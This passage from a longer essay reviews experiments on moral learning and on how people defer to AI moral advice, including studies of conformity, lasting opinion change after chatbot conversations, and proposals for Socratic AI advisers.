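Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, points out that "learning" is a success term. Someone who comes to believe something false has changed her mind without learning anything. Railton thinks researchers can study moral learning without first deciding which moral theory is correct, because the main theories share some criteria. Moral inquiry is meant to be impartial, general and consistent, and it doesn't rest on anyone's special authority. It guides thought and action, and it treats harm and benefit to other people as relevant. These criteria don't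 settle what Daniel should do about his father's shop, but they help distinguish experiments that measured better judgment from those that measured only a change in judgment.

### Learning from feedback

People readily apply a rule with no moral content to new cases. In the experiments in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), kidnappers hold two groups of strangers and will kill whichever group the participant does not save. Each group appears as the face of a die, with small human figures inside the spots. The groups are the same size, but one die has fewer spots with more people in each. For 30 rounds, computer feedback marked saving the group with fewer spots as correct for some participants and saving the group with more spots as correct for others. A third set of participants got no feedback. All 130 participants then judged 20 new pairs without feedback, and those who had learned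 a rule kept to it. People trained to prefer fewer spots did so in 94 per cent of the training rounds and 97 per cent of the new ones.

The number of spots has no bearing on whom to save, so these people had learned only which answers the computer would mark as correct. Their answers would still be an almost perfect result on a carelessly designed test of whether teaching transfers.

A second experiment, with 240 people, used the same training and then made the groups unequal in size. This is how often people saved the larger group:

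| Training | Larger group had fewer spots | Larger group had more spots |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that favoured the larger group | 96% | 97% |
| No feedback | 89% | 85% |
| Rule that favoured the smaller group | 66% | 67% |

People mostly dropped the rule when following it would have led to more deaths, as the paper emphasises, but those whose rule conflicted with saving the larger group still saved it about 20 percentage points less often than people who got no feedback. Nearly all careful people think it is better to save more lives when nothing else differs. By that standard, the conflicting rule made people's judgment worse. This is therefore one of the few experiments on moral learning that measured the quality of people's judgment as well as whether it changed.

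Outside the laboratory, people more often learn by seeing how their decisions turn out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied this kind of learning in four experiments with 2,328 people in total. Each person faced 13 different dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants read what happened next. For half of them, chosen at random, breaking the rule for the greater good always turned out well and following it always turned out badly. For the other half, the outcomes were reversed.

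In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52 to 68 per cent in the group that saw it succeed, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the group that saw rules succeed. The effect also carried over to questions without feedback. In the second experiment, people divided £200 between two charities. One promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supports conventional medical research. People who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from those who had seen rules succeed. That difference was barely significant. In a larger repeat with 834 people, the average effect on donations was too small to detect, and the effect was clear only among people who seemed to have learned a general strategy. In the last experiment, such people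 still showed the effect about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study by other researchers.

This is better evidence of carry-over than the hostage experiment provides, because the dilemmas differed from one another and the donations were real. But it shows only that people's judgments changed, not that they improved. Chance decided which lesson each person learned, and the two lessons moved people in opposite directions on the same question about the charities, so they can't both have been improvements. Maier and colleagues say they don't know whether rules or cost–benefit reasoning work better in real life. People did learn what worked in the invented world of the experiment, but real outcomes are a less reliable guide because they depend partly on luck, as when a reckless driver gets home safely.

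The outcomes changed people's choices more consistently than their ratings of how morally right each act was. So Dishaw's distinction between judging an act wrong and deciding what to do also matters in practice. A test of moral judgments alone could have missed some of what these people learned.

### Thought experiments that change minds

Philosophers often teach with invented cases. In the *footbridge dilemma*, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Few people approve of pushing him. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked people to imagine that they were equally likely to be any of the six people at risk, a version of John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. Someone in that position has a five in six chance of surviving if the man is pushed and a one in six chance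 if he isn't. People said what they would want for themselves and then judged the original dilemma. They approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise. Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, the exercise also made people more likely to favor the greater good in judgments about medicine and self-driving cars, and in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity.

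One of these experiments, with 735 people, tested whether impartiality caused the effect. In the dilemma, a self-driving car can save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger. Some people imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which gives each of the ten people equal weight. Others imagined a nine in ten chance, which requires the same arithmetic and effort to take other people's perspectives. The first group favoured saving the pedestrians more than the second group did.

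The clearest sign of better judgment comes from a later study, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), which asked who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In the veil-of-ignorance exercise, participants imagined that they were equally likely to be either patient. They could then expect 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 more years if the older patient got the ventilator, and 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 if the younger one did. Older participants usually opposed giving it to the younger patient, but after the exercise they supported it. The result held in samples of 414 and 1,276 people. Most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the judge's own age, even though they can reasonably disagree about who should get the ventilator.

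Even so, the exercise favours some moral views over others. Giving people an equal chance of being anyone affected makes saving the most lives, or the most years of life, the selfish choice. That leaves little room for the objection that pushing a man off a bridge treats him as a tool. The order in which people receive the information may also matter, as *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) found with dilemmas about self-driving cars. In both studies by Huang's teams, people practised on a dilemma and then judged the same one again, so neither study tested whether practising on the ventilator dilemma, for example, makes people fairer about a different question, such as who should pay for a village's flood defences.

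A single case can also make people less supportive of acting for the greater good. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used a dilemma in which a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save five patients. Almost everyone says this would be wrong, yet most people agree that, when lives are at stake, people should do whatever is necessary to save the most. After judging the surgeon's case, people agreed with that principle less than a control group did, and the difference lasted for at least six hours. In a second experiment, the researchers waited six hours before first asking some people about the principle. A randomly chosen member of the control group then had about a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with it more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had read the surgeon's case.

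The results come only from people who returned for the second session, 67 of 195 in the first experiment and 117 of 373 in the second, although the researchers found no reliable difference between them and those who didn't return. The experiments measured whether people believed a principle, not how they judged new cases. Still, people became more consistent in one respect, since accepting that principle without qualification conflicts with condemning the surgeon. They would have been just as consistent if they had kept the principle and approved of the surgeon, so consistency can't show which belief to give up.

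The same question arises when people judge two cases side by side. In the *trolley problem*, diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills one person on another track. In a second case, pushing a man into the trolley's path also saves five and kills one. When people judge the cases separately, most approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You’re Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people judged the cases more consistently when they considered them together. That is an improvement only if the cases are morally alike. Many philosophers think they aren't, because the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the other track is a side effect of diverting it.

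### From the classroom to the canteen

Ethics classes are closer to ordinary teaching, with reading, arguments and discussion. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, have tracked what students bought to eat after a class on the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer chose this topic for *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) partly because philosophers who write about it widely agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat.

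In the team's first study, 1,143 students studied either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article and discussed it for 50 minutes. A few days later, 43 per cent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Campus receipts were available for 495 students. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent in the meat group and did not change in the charity group.

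All the teaching assistants in that study were vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of an optional film about factory farming. The 2021 study involved 944 students, and its teaching assistants had a variety of diets. About half of the classes watched the film. Among the 113 students whose purchases the researchers could follow, the share of purchases with meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent after the class. The comparison group was 226 students from outside the three courses. The pandemic prevented the researchers from finding out whether the change lasted. At Occidental College, Jalil and colleagues followed 215 economics students for an academic year. After a lesson on meat's effects on the climate and on health, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, but it had almost returned to its starting level by the end of the year.

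If the philosophers' consensus is right, these students' conduct improved, which most studies of moral teaching can't show. But the lesson and the test were both about meat. A student might stop buying burgers and still, like Hills's Eleanor, have no idea what to think about fish. The researchers could have tested understanding by leaving fishing, leather or experiments on mice out of the lesson and then asking about them.

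Other evidence on ethics teaching is less encouraging. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that studies of business and medical ethics classes tend to find modest effects or none on people's intentions and on their behaviour in laboratory tasks. They add that the studies' flaws would, if anything, make the classes look more effective than they are. Professional ethicists also behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and not stealing library books. However, the ethicists may have behaved worse without their training, and conduct is only indirect evidence of judgment.

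It is therefore fair to expect a small gain from an AI teacher, and detecting one takes a large study. Suppose lessons raise the share of correct verdicts from 60 to 65 per cent. Even if every answer were independent, experimenters would need nearly 1,500 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A study with 50 pupils in each group could easily miss a gain of that size, whether the teacher was a human or an AI.

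### What years of training do for philosophers

Philosophers have had far more moral instruction than any experiment could provide. Tobia et al. explain that relying on philosophers' intuitions requires showing that they differ from other people's and are better, meaning less influenced by irrelevant factors. The order in which someone reads two stories is clearly an irrelevant factor.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers resist the influence of the order in which cases are presented. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases about familiar puzzles, including whether it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and whether careless people deserve more blame when their carelessness happens to hurt someone. Order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also substantially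 affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether more reflection would make philosophers' judgments less biased. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of the order in which scenarios appeared. It also did not reduce the effect of wording in a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which the same programme can be described as saving 200 or letting 400 die. Philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other academics, and those already familiar with the problems did no better.

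It is plausible that the puzzles are famous because they pull people in two directions, and that philosophers are steadier on ordinary cases. The trolley results therefore don't show that philosophical training is useless for judging Lena. Philosophers might also be better at tasks these studies did not include, such as finding the flaw in an argument. Tobia et al. call the evidence against philosophers' intuitions limited.

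Another reply is that an earlier case can teach people something about a later one. Horne and colleagues count it as belief revision when a story about a surgeon changes what people think of a principle, so by this reply it shouldn't count as bias when a philosopher's judgment of one case affects the next. But Horne and colleagues compared people who had read the surgeon's case with people who hadn't, so the first group had more information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers had all read the same cases, in different orders, before they judged the general principles. If the cases had simply taught them something, they should have judged the principles in about the same way.

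Experimenters could test an AI's teaching for order effects by giving two groups of pupils the same lessons in opposite orders and comparing their final judgments of unseen cases. If pupils who discussed Amina before Tom end up more lenient than those who discussed Tom first, at least part of what they took from the lessons isn't a response to reasons. But if years of philosophy don't protect people from order effects, a week with an AI probably won't either, so it would be unfair to blame the AI's own judgment if its pupils show them.

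### How far a lesson reaches

Researchers distinguish *near transfer*, to cases much like those in the lesson, from *far transfer*, to cases that look different but where the same idea applies. The hostage experiment tested very near transfer, and Maier and colleagues used dilemmas that were less alike. But none of these experiments gave people a teacher's reasons and then scored their verdicts on different cases, as the teaching-transfer test would. Research on how people learn gives some idea of what that test would find.

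A lot depends on what the learner takes the lesson to be about. Maier and colleagues describe people as keeping a tally of how often each strategy works. For someone who starts with no opinion, the estimate would be:

estimated chance of a good outcome = (1 + good outcomes so far) ÷ (2 + all outcomes so far)

Suppose a woman weighs costs and benefits in six dilemmas, acting in three and holding back in three, and all six turn out well. If she credits the strategy, she puts its chance of success at 7 ÷ 8, or about 88 per cent, and will use it again in quite different situations. If she instead credits acting or holding back, each gets 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent, and she has learned nothing that would help her choose between them. In the second experiment, when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, learning about the strategy best explained the choices of 89 per cent of people. When rules succeeded,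 it best explained the choices of only 28 per cent, and most people seemed to learn about acting and holding back. The researchers suggest that people saw less evidence for each rule because "tell the truth" and "do not kill" are separate rules, while weighing costs and benefits is a single strategy. An AI that taught ten moral rules with one example each might have the same problem.

Learners must also notice that an old lesson applies, which they rarely do unprompted. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, which Horne and colleagues cite, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then tried to work out how doctors could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the surrounding healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions,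 but many people didn't think to use the general's story until someone gave them a hint. People were more likely to find the solution if they had first compared two different stories that shared it.

Comparing cases works because it helps pupils set aside the details that differ and see the structure the cases share. A pupil who studies only Amina's case may think it is about accidents. If she compares it with a case about a plumber who misses his sister's birthday dinner to stop a neighbour's flat from flooding, when no one else can come, she can see that in both cases somebody urgently needed help and nobody else could give it. She should then find it easier to see why Lena, whom nobody at the accident needed, has no such excuse. Changing one detail in a minimal pair shows that the detail matters but leaves the rest of the story in place, so a moral course probably needs both kinds of comparison.

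Asking pupils to explain things to themselves often helps too, for the similar reason that looking for an explanation leads people to look for a broad pattern. But in experiments on category learning by Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder, prompting learners to explain led them to overgeneralise when the pattern had exceptions. Something similar may happen in ethics. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, while people who thought about their intuitions did not. The effect on how much they weighed consequences was inconsistent across three experiments. Greater sensitivity to a norm might make judgment better or worse, depending on whether the norm fits the case.

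The duty to keep promises has many exceptions, and particularists would expect to find exceptions nearly everywhere in ethics. Suppose a pupil explains to herself that Tom was wrong to cancel because "it is wrong to let down someone who relied on your promise." This gives the right verdict on Tom and on most other broken promises. But Ravi's seller may also have relied on him, perhaps by turning away another buyer. If the pupil applies her explanation without exception, she will condemn Ravi, even though the seller got the promise by lying.

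The effect of self-explanation on pupils' test scores depends on how many exceptions the test includes. In an invented example, pupils who explain the cases to themselves judge 95 per cent of ordinary broken promises correctly but only 25 per cent of the exceptions, while other pupils judge 75 per cent of each kind correctly. If one test case in ten is an exception, the explainers score 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 25% = 88%, compared with 75 per cent for the others. If half the cases are exceptions, the explainers score 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 25% = 60%, and explaining seems to have done harm. Experimenters should therefore report results for the two kinds of case separately.

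A teacher can also introduce the exceptions before the pupil has settled on a rule. An AI might present Tom and Ravi together and ask why reliance counts in one case but not the other. The pupil would then look for a rule that covers both, such as the rule that people can't demand the benefit of a promise they obtained by deceit. This might even help her with Marek, whose landlord used a threat instead of a lie.

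## What AI moral advice does to people's own judgment

Most researchers who study AI moral advice use a simpler test than the teaching-transfer test. They give people a moral problem and advice from an AI, then record whether people's answers to that problem move towards the advice. The answers usually do, but it is harder to tell whether people have learned a reason or only gone along with the AI, and only a reason would help them with the next problem.

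### A laptop promised to an uncle

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish deferring to advice from being persuaded by the reasons behind it. They ran three experiments in the UK using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants rated what the seller should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous option).

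In the first experiment, 189 people judged six dilemmas, each after reading four sentences of advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some people thought a philosopher had written it. Some people read only generous advice and others only selfish advice, and the two groups' answers differed by 13 to 15 points. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but they were swayed no more by advice they thought was his. Nobody judged the dilemmas without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the generous advice, the selfish advice or both changed people's answers.

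In the second experiment, 490 people judged one dilemma, about either the laptop or a used car, before and after reading advice. After their first judgment, they asked questions of "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. Everyone then read sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI had been helpful or useless earlier. Generous advice had a smaller effect, which also didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

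So earned trust did not explain why people deferred to AdviceAI. The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether they were weighing its reasons or accepting any recommendation that looked respectable. This time AdviceAI was always helpful beforehand and always recommended the selfish option. One group read good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma that made the text about as long. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels approve of the sale.

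A recommendation with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than one with no reasons. Going by the published averages, people moved about 10 points towards the selfish option when given good reasons and about 7 when given none. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

If people had changed their minds because they appreciated the reasons, removing the reasons should have weakened the effect. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as nothing in it looks badly wrong. People who read good reasons changed their views hardly any more than others did, but they were more inclined to say that the reasons had made them rethink.

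This is decent evidence of deference, but the version without reasons still implied one. Its retelling of the dilemma mentioned that the uncle would pay $200 and the online buyer $300, which is most of the case for selling online, so readers could easily have supplied the reason themselves. The "good" reasons were also fairly weak. One was that the uncle would probably understand, and a reader who ignored that was arguably showing good judgment. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a small benefit from reasons.

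Even a perfect tie would not rule out that people learn from reasons, because they answered the same dilemma again straight away, with the advice in front of them. Suppose an AI had told one group only that the seller should keep the promise, and had also told a second group that the uncle had stopped looking for a laptop because of it. Both groups might move equally far. A week later, they hear about a woman who has promised her old bicycle to a neighbour and then gets a better offer. The neighbour has already turned down another bicycle. Only the second group has learned a reason that also applies to her. The reasons could therefore help people judge the new case even if they made no difference to the original answers.

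### When reasons make a difference

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, got a similar result with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man to his death would save five people. Their 1,269 participants first read an exchange in which ChatGPT advised for or against pushing him. For some participants, the researchers deleted ChatGPT's argument and kept only its recommendation. For some, they attributed the same words to an unnamed moral adviser. These are the shares of people who then said that pushing the man was right:

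| Advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice mattered a great deal, but the argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find the dilemma unpleasant and welcome any way out of it. Those who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though the wording was the same and they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. They seem to have been justifying a choice they had already made.

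But the footbridge dilemma is a poor test of the effect of explanations, because many people think of the arguments without help, both that five lives outweigh one and that it is wrong to use a man as a tool. The participants also judged the dilemma only once, so nobody knows what they thought before the advice.

In another recent experiment, giving reasons made a large difference. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, asked 165 people in Russia to judge 18 moral dilemmas. One group first heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI's, answer each one. Twelve of the answers went against what people there normally think. A second group heard the same answers with a sentence or two of justification, such as that one option would save more lives. A third group joined a video call with six actors who all gave those answers, and a control group judged the dilemmas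 with no outside influence.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity on an index where lower scores mean more conformity. People who heard only the AI's answers averaged 1.56, people who also heard its reasons averaged 1.23, and people on the call with the actors averaged 1.12. With reasons, the AI was about as influential as a unanimous crowd. Participants also wrote their answers down in private, and those who heard the AI's reasons seem to have believed what they said aloud. Their spoken answers differed from their written ones 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in the group with the actors.

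Perhaps reasons mattered here because the AI's answers were surprising. In interviews, people who had heard only the answers tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or badly trained. Advice to take an extra $100 needs little justification, but people may consider advice that sounds wrong only if it comes with a reason. If so, explanations matter most where an AI disagrees with ordinary opinion, which is also where people could learn the most from a better judge.

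The interviews also suggest a less encouraging explanation, that people may have deferred to the AI because a few philosophical phrases made it seem qualified. One man who heard the AI's reasons supposed that it "has all these moral norms uploaded into him." The experiment had no group that heard fluent but empty reasons, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Advice that goes against accepted norms

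Commonly held moral views also limit how much advice can change people's choices. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,579 participants in total. In the first, which used dilemmas about sacrificing one person for the greater good, advice to follow a moral rule changed people's choices, but advice to make the sacrifice had little effect. In the fourth, people read advice after making a decision, and those who had chosen a selfish option were more willing to abandon it than those who had chosen a generous one. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people moved towards an AI's advice, especially when it was based on moral rules.

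In the laptop experiments, by contrast, selfish advice moved people further than generous advice did. This may be partly because people already leaned towards generosity. In the third experiment, the average first answer of those who later read good reasons or none was 25 points on the generous side, which left far more room to move towards selfishness. Wolff's participants chose between two options, so small shifts of opinion may not have changed their choices.

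In Wolff's third experiment, people received advice from an AI and a human at once. When the two disagreed, people followed each about half the time, depending partly on which they found more helpful. When the advisers agreed, people were much more likely to choose what they recommended. A good moral judge who sees past a common prejudice will usually lack such agreement. In a slave-owning society, for example, most other advisers would have disagreed with an abolitionist. If her pupils learned little, prevailing opinion might explain it better than any fault in her judgment.

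### Changes that last two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of a conversation wear off. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant.

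After rating each act, people talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. For the other four, the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. People rated the acts again straight after each conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later:

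| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Talked about something else | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes had not faded after two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle, so drift might explain some of the change. Comparison with the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because their average combines high and low starting ratings, whose opposite drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

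If the effect is real, it shows that the chatbot influenced people's judgments but not that it improved them. The chatbot chose its side based on a number, without regard to the merits of the case. Two people who disagreed about the teacher would have heard opposite arguments, and both would probably have changed their views. Both changes would be improvements only if the right view lies between their original ones.

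A lasting change of mind is more clearly good when the facts are known. As Landes, Francis and Everett recount, Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Because conspiracy theories are usually false, that lasting reduction is usually an improvement, whereas a lasting change of mind about the judge and his friend could be for the worse.

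Teng's participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot had not been instructed to argue about punishment, and its effect on these ratings was smaller and less consistent. Someone who came to see why hitting the student was worse than she had thought would probably want it punished more severely. The weak effect is therefore a slight hint that people had absorbed a rating more than a reason, although views on punishment also depend on other things, such as whether it would do any good.

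Some studies judge behavior by a standard clear enough to show harm. Wolff describes experiments by Leib and colleagues in which AI advice encouraging dishonesty led people to break rules more often, to the same extent as similar advice from people. Advice that encouraged honesty did little good. These participants, too, acted on advice they had just read, so the experiments don't show whether the advice made them less honest later.

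### The nearest thing to a trial

None of these experiments seems to have tested people on moral cases they had not read advice about or discussed with the AI. This is understandable, since the researchers wanted to know whether people follow AI advice, and the natural way to test that is with the dilemma the advice was about.

Ethics courses are a more promising place to find a test of teaching. In *Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course*, Wang (2026) studied first-year medical students in China who used chatbots in a cell biology course meant to strengthen their bioethics. Wang compared four Chinese language models and assessed the students with questionnaires and laboratory reports. The report markers did not know which group each student was in. These measures are sensible for a course, but a student may discuss patient consent fluently in a report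 and still misjudge a new case about a hospital that sells leftover tissue.

*Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* has a stronger design but a different subject. In this randomised experiment, some students took a four-week information ethics module, which included discussion of dilemmas, as part of their regular coursework, while others continued their coursework unchanged. Afterwards, students who took the module scored three quarters of a standard deviation higher on ethical judgment about AI. This is a large gain for ethics teaching, and part of it remained four weeks later. The lessons taught students about AI, so the result does not show what people could learn from AI's moral explanations.

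There seems to be no published trial in which people study an AI's moral explanations and then judge new cases on their own. One could exist, though, in the large literature on teaching ethics to doctors, nurses and managers.

A small version would not be hard to run. The follow-up in Hong Kong took people about three minutes, and a few new cases would have added only a few more. After discussing a manager who promotes his incompetent relative, people could have judged a head teacher who gives the school's catering contract to a cousin with a poor hygiene record. Researchers would also need a group that heard only the chatbot's verdict on the manager. To test teaching, they would let the chatbot argue for the view it considers right, since they can learn nothing about its own judgment if they tell it which view to argue for.

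### What a high rating leaves out

In the study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* reports on an earlier study in which an AI's answers to moral questions were rated better than people's answers. The earlier study's lead researcher, Eyal Aharoni, wanted to test chatbots against philosophy professors next.

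These results are impressive for AI as a writer of advice, because Appiah has spent his career on ethics. Readers with a problem of their own could reasonably take the ratings as a sign that a chatbot is worth consulting. But the raters may be unable to tell good moral advice from advice that merely sounds good, which is Cholbi's credentials problem.

The ratings also don't measure the reader's own judgment. Someone may give a reply the top rating for thoughtfulness but be unable to say, an hour later, which consideration decided the matter. An irritating reply may teach her more, as the coach's replies may have done for one dissatisfied Othello player.

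People's ratings of an adviser do not reliably predict how much its advice will influence them. In the second laptop experiment, people's ratings of the helpful and useless versions of AdviceAI differed by 71 points out of 100 before they read its advice on the dilemma, yet both versions influenced them about equally. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with over 2,600 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. This wariness may do little to protect people from AI influence, since Landes, Francis and Everett's participants also trusted the human philosopher more but followed the AI's advice just as much.

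The wariness may not last either. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), people at first say they would prefer ethical advice from a person, but they struggle to tell human advice from AI advice, and they trust AI more as they see more of its guidance. If Trattner's theory about trust and checking is right, people who have used a good adviser for a long time may examine its reasons less carefully and learn less from them.

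### Losing practice

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) argued that people develop moral skills through repeated practice, and that technology could take away opportunities for it. Craft workers lost skills in this way when machines took over their work. Vallor thought technology could also help people become more morally skilled.

Wolff applies the idea to AI advice and calls the process moral offloading. A person who asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister an unwelcome truth avoids some of the discomfort of working it out herself, but people may learn to judge by thinking through such decisions. In Wolff's experiments, advice also reduced people's sense of responsibility in some of the less severe dilemmas. Someone who feels that a decision was partly the AI's may be less inclined to learn from how it turned out.

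Relying on AI for moral advice could plausibly weaken people's own judgment. Something similar has happened in mathematics, where students did worse after practising with an unrestricted chatbot. For ethics it remains a conjecture, because the experiments on AI moral advice last from a few minutes to two weeks, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill acquired over decades. People have also always asked friends, parents and priests what to do, without obviously losing the ability to judge for themselves. The main difference with a chatbot is that people can consult it at any hour, as often as they like, without being asked for advice in return.

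The teaching-transfer test could miss deskilling. An AI might explain Tom's case so well that people judge Lena's case better the following week, while the habit of asking it about everything could make them worse judges over five years. To measure the habit's effect, researchers could assign some people to take their own moral problems to an AI for six months and others to work through theirs without one, then test both groups without AI. Simply comparing existing users with non-users would not isolate the effect, because people who seek AI advice may have been less confident judges to begin with.

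### Advisers that ask questions

One way to keep people in practice is to build an adviser that does not give them the answer. Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed an AI that would question its users, point out gaps in their reasoning and supply relevant facts, but leave the conclusion to them. If a user brought up Lena's driver's-seat decision, the AI might ask what the ambulance crew still needed from Lena and what her friend had been counting on.

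Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour an AI adviser that aims to inspire users instead of having them defer to it. Landes, Francis and Everett think language models have no concern for the truth, but they argue that this doesn't matter when a user changes her mind because of her own assessment of a reason.

That may be too generous to the user, who can assess only what the adviser shows her. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an uneducated slave about how to double the area of a square. The slave makes two wrong guesses, admits that he doesn't know, and eventually agrees to the right answer. Socrates says he has only asked questions, but he also draws the diagonal that solves the problem. A chatbot can likewise lead a user toward a conclusion without stating it, by asking about Lena's duty to the injured but never about her friend's exam.

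Other designs give the user more to consider while withholding the AI's opinion. Wolff suggests that advisers could drop the recommendation and offer thoughts on every option. One of the researchers in the Knowledge at Wharton story likes to ask AI how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would see a problem. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), the AI argued against whichever answer a person gave. The researchers told participants that it had a counterargument ready for either answer and had not found their answer to be wrong, so they could consider the argument without treating it as the AI's verdict.

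All of these make it harder to copy the AI. In the nutrition experiments, explanations taught more when they came without a recommendation, which gives some reason to expect that people would learn more here too. But their progress would also be weaker evidence about the AI. The argument for a questioning adviser is that its bad judgment does little harm because the user does the judging, and for the same reason its good judgment would explain little of the user's progress.

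Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that AI A judges promises well and AI B judges them badly, though both are pleasant and fluent. Researchers test each AI with three kinds of lesson and measure how far its pupils' scores on unseen settled cases change, compared with untaught people:

| What the AI gives its pupils | Pupils of AI A | Pupils of AI B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
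| Questions only | +6 points | +5 points | 1 point |
| Reasons, but no verdicts | +8 points | −1 point | 9 points |
| Reasons and verdicts | +10 points | −6 points | 16 points |

Asking questions is the safest way for the AIs to teach, because even AI B's pupils improve by thinking harder about each case. Since this helps both groups of pupils, it hardly distinguishes the two AIs. The gap between the AIs is widest when they give reasons and verdicts, but some of it comes from pupils imitating their AI, which leads to good marks for AI A's pupils and bad marks for AI B's.

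Having the AI give reasons without verdicts is probably the best compromise for testing it. The AI has to show what it treats as important, but the people it teaches can't simply copy its verdicts.

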